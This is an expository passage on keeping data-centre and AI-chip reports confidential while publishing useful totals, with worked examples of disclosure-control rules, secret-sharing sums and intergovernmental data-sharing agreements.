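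Community advocates want more information made public. AI Now Institute's *Transparency* asks states to rule out trade-secret exceptions for energy, water, noise, tax breaks and the names of all the companies involved, and to require monthly reports on electricity and water use. It cites a count that found 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed confidentiality agreements. Residents there may have to comment on a project without knowing whose it is. Developers reply that publicity can alert competitors and affect negotiations over tax incentives.

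The developers' second reason is weak from the public's point of view, since taxpayers fund the incentives. The first has some force before a company buys land, but much less afterwards. Pima County, Arizona, has a reasonable compromise. Confidentiality agreements there expire 90 days before a public vote on a project, so the developer can choose a site in private and residents still have time to study the details.

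The AI Now Institute also wants companies to hand over digital copies of documents, because records that officials view only in person or on a video call may never become available to the public. This conflicts with on-site viewing, which US bank regulators adopted to protect sensitive files. The conflict is limited, because residents rarely need a floor plan and inspectors rarely need to take away more than the inventory. Subodha Kumar of Temple University similarly advises companies, in TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, to separate operational transparency from "sensitive architectural information".

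Operators' claims that their electricity figures are secret are stronger for some sites than for others. Last year's total for a large campus adds little to existing public estimates. From a small site's total, a competitor might learn for the first time how busy the operator is. Most data centres still refuse to disclose their electricity and water use (Hale, 2026, *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*).

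### How a total reveals its parts

A government that keeps individual reports secret may still want to publish totals. Suppose three firms have all the H100s in a region. The first has 60,000, the second 30,000 and the third 10,000, and the regulator publishes the total of 100,000. The second firm subtracts its own 30,000 and learns that the other two have 70,000 between them, so the largest has at most 70,000, only 17 percent above the true figure. If the second and third firms share their figures with each other, they can calculate the largest firm's figure exactly.

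Statistical offices use rules to detect such cases. Under the p-percent rule, an office withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. The office would withhold this total if p were 20 but publish it if p were 10.

Withholding one number is often not enough. The following table adds a second region and a second chip model, with all figures in thousands:

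| Region | H100 | H200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Withheld | 400 | 500 |
| South | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Both | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A reader can subtract 400 from 500 and recover the withheld 100. If the office also withholds the 400, the reader can find it by subtracting 200 from 600 in the H200 column. To protect the three firms' figure and still publish all the totals, the office has to withhold all four figures inside the table. The reader then learns only that the North has between zero and 400,000 H100s.

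Publishing totals for broader categories loses less information. The office could publish only the combined total for both regions, 400,000 H100s, which covers more firms. This doesn't conceal a firm's capacity if that firm dominates both regions. National totals have the same problem in a small country where one company operates most of the capacity.

Publishing totals later and less often helps protect commercial secrets. Suppose the regional total rises from 100,000 to 150,000 chips in one quarter. If the second firm knows that neither it nor the third bought any, it can work out that the largest firm added 50,000. By the time a yearly total appears, those chips are probably in use and suppliers can no longer exploit the order. Delay doesn't protect addresses, because an address will be as useful to a saboteur in two years as it is now.

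### Adding figures without revealing them

A regulator that holds every report can calculate the total itself. Secure multiparty computation is useful when no single body is allowed to see all the figures, for example because companies keep their own reports. The simplest form computes a sum using secret sharing.

Take the same three firms, with 60, 30 and 10 thousand chips. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, which means that they keep only the last three digits of any result. Each firm splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to it. The first firm picks 417 and 805 at random, then chooses 838 because the three add up to 2,060, which becomes 60. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others:

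| From | To firm 1 | To firm 2 | To firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (60) | 417 | 805 | 838 |
| Firm 2 (30) | 92 | 561 | 377 |
| Firm 3 (10) | 730 | 148 | 132 |
| Sum, last three digits | 239 | 514 | 347 |

Each firm adds up the shares in its column and announces the result. The announced sums, 239, 514 and 347, add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000. This total is correct, although no firm has shown anyone its own figure. The second firm has seen only one share from the first, 805, which is equally likely whatever the first firm's figure is. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or the result would be ambiguous.

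Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed a similar system for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012). Regulators want to know how much risk has built up across the financial system, but each bank treats its positions as secret. The researchers showed how banks could jointly calculate sums, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party. They illustrated the method with property loans at three large US banks.

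One such measure, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the firms' shares. For the three chip owners it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, on a scale where 1 means that one firm owns all the chips. An AI regulator could use it to see whether computing power is becoming more concentrated.

The calculation keeps the inputs secret, but the results can reveal them. Suppose the firms publish both the total of 100 and the index of 0.46. The second firm can work out that the squares of all three figures add up to 4,600. After subtracting its own figure of 30 and that figure's square, it knows that the other two figures add up to 70 and their squares to 3,700. Only 60 and 10 fit, so the firm knows its competitors' exact figures and can probably guess which is which. A regulator therefore has to apply the same rules to a jointly calculated result as to any other published total, and consider all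 its publications together.

Firms can also collude. The second and third firms could work out the first firm's 60 by pooling their shares and the announced sums, although with only three firms they could also do this by subtracting their own figures from the total. With 15 firms, all of the other 14 would have to collude. To send fewer messages, each firm could instead send shares to three independent servers, perhaps run by the regulator, an audit office and an industry association. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers used such an arrangement to trade production contracts. They submitted secret bids, and three organisations jointly calculated the market price. The bids stayed secret as long as the organisations did not conspire.

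False inputs are the hardest problem for a regulator. If the first firm enters 45 instead of 60, the total is 85 and nobody notices. If a firm types 600 instead of 60 by mistake, the others will see that the total is absurd but not whose figure is wrong. A firm could prove cryptographically that its input matches the chip list it has already committed to, and inspectors could check that list against the hardware. These checks make the system slower and more complicated, so it is probably not worth the trouble where companies already trust the regulator with their reports.

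### Sharing between governments

Governments have more reason to use such methods, because they often don't trust one another with a full register. The United States has records of chips shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia may soon have a list of chips in its data centres. The two could use a calculation called private set intersection to find serial numbers that were shipped but are missing from the Malaysian list, without sharing the names of Malaysian tenants or Nvidia's full customer records. Either side could still invent or omit serial numbers, so each would need a way to check the other's list.

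Tax treaties offer a model for ordinary exchanges of reports. Under Article 26 of the OECD's model convention, a country that receives tax information must keep it as secret as its own and may use it only for tax purposes, unless both countries' laws permit another use and the supplying country agrees. The more general Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.

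An agreement to share chip reports would first have to define what the reports may be used for. Malaysia might be willing to help trace a stolen shipment but not to help the United States decide which Chinese tenants to restrict next. A purpose defined only as "export enforcement" would allow both. The agreement should also limit what each side sends. To answer a question about 50 serial numbers, Malaysia needs to send 50 results, and perhaps the addresses of any suspicious chips, but not its whole register.

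The two countries must also count chips the same way. If the United States recorded a shipment when it left and Malaysia recorded it when the chips were installed, thousands of chips would appear to be missing every month. Investigators would waste time looking for them or get used to ignoring discrepancies.

The receiving country's laws may be the greatest obstacle to keeping shared reports confidential. Once Malaysian information is in a US agency's files, journalists can request it and a congressional committee may demand it. The US government can promise to resist journalists' requests if an exemption applies, but it cannot promise that Congress will never see the file. It should tell Malaysia this before Malaysia agrees, so that Malaysia can tell its companies. The agreement can still require consent before officials pass information to a third country, and a warning within a fixed time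 if anyone demands or steals it.

Both sides would need to get something from the agreement. Malaysia has asked for a list of Nvidia's buyers, and an agreement that only sent Malaysian data to Washington would be hard to defend in Malaysia. The agreement should also specify what happens if it ends. Each government can delete the other's files and let an auditor confirm the deletion, but an intelligence agency that has already read the addresses will still know them.
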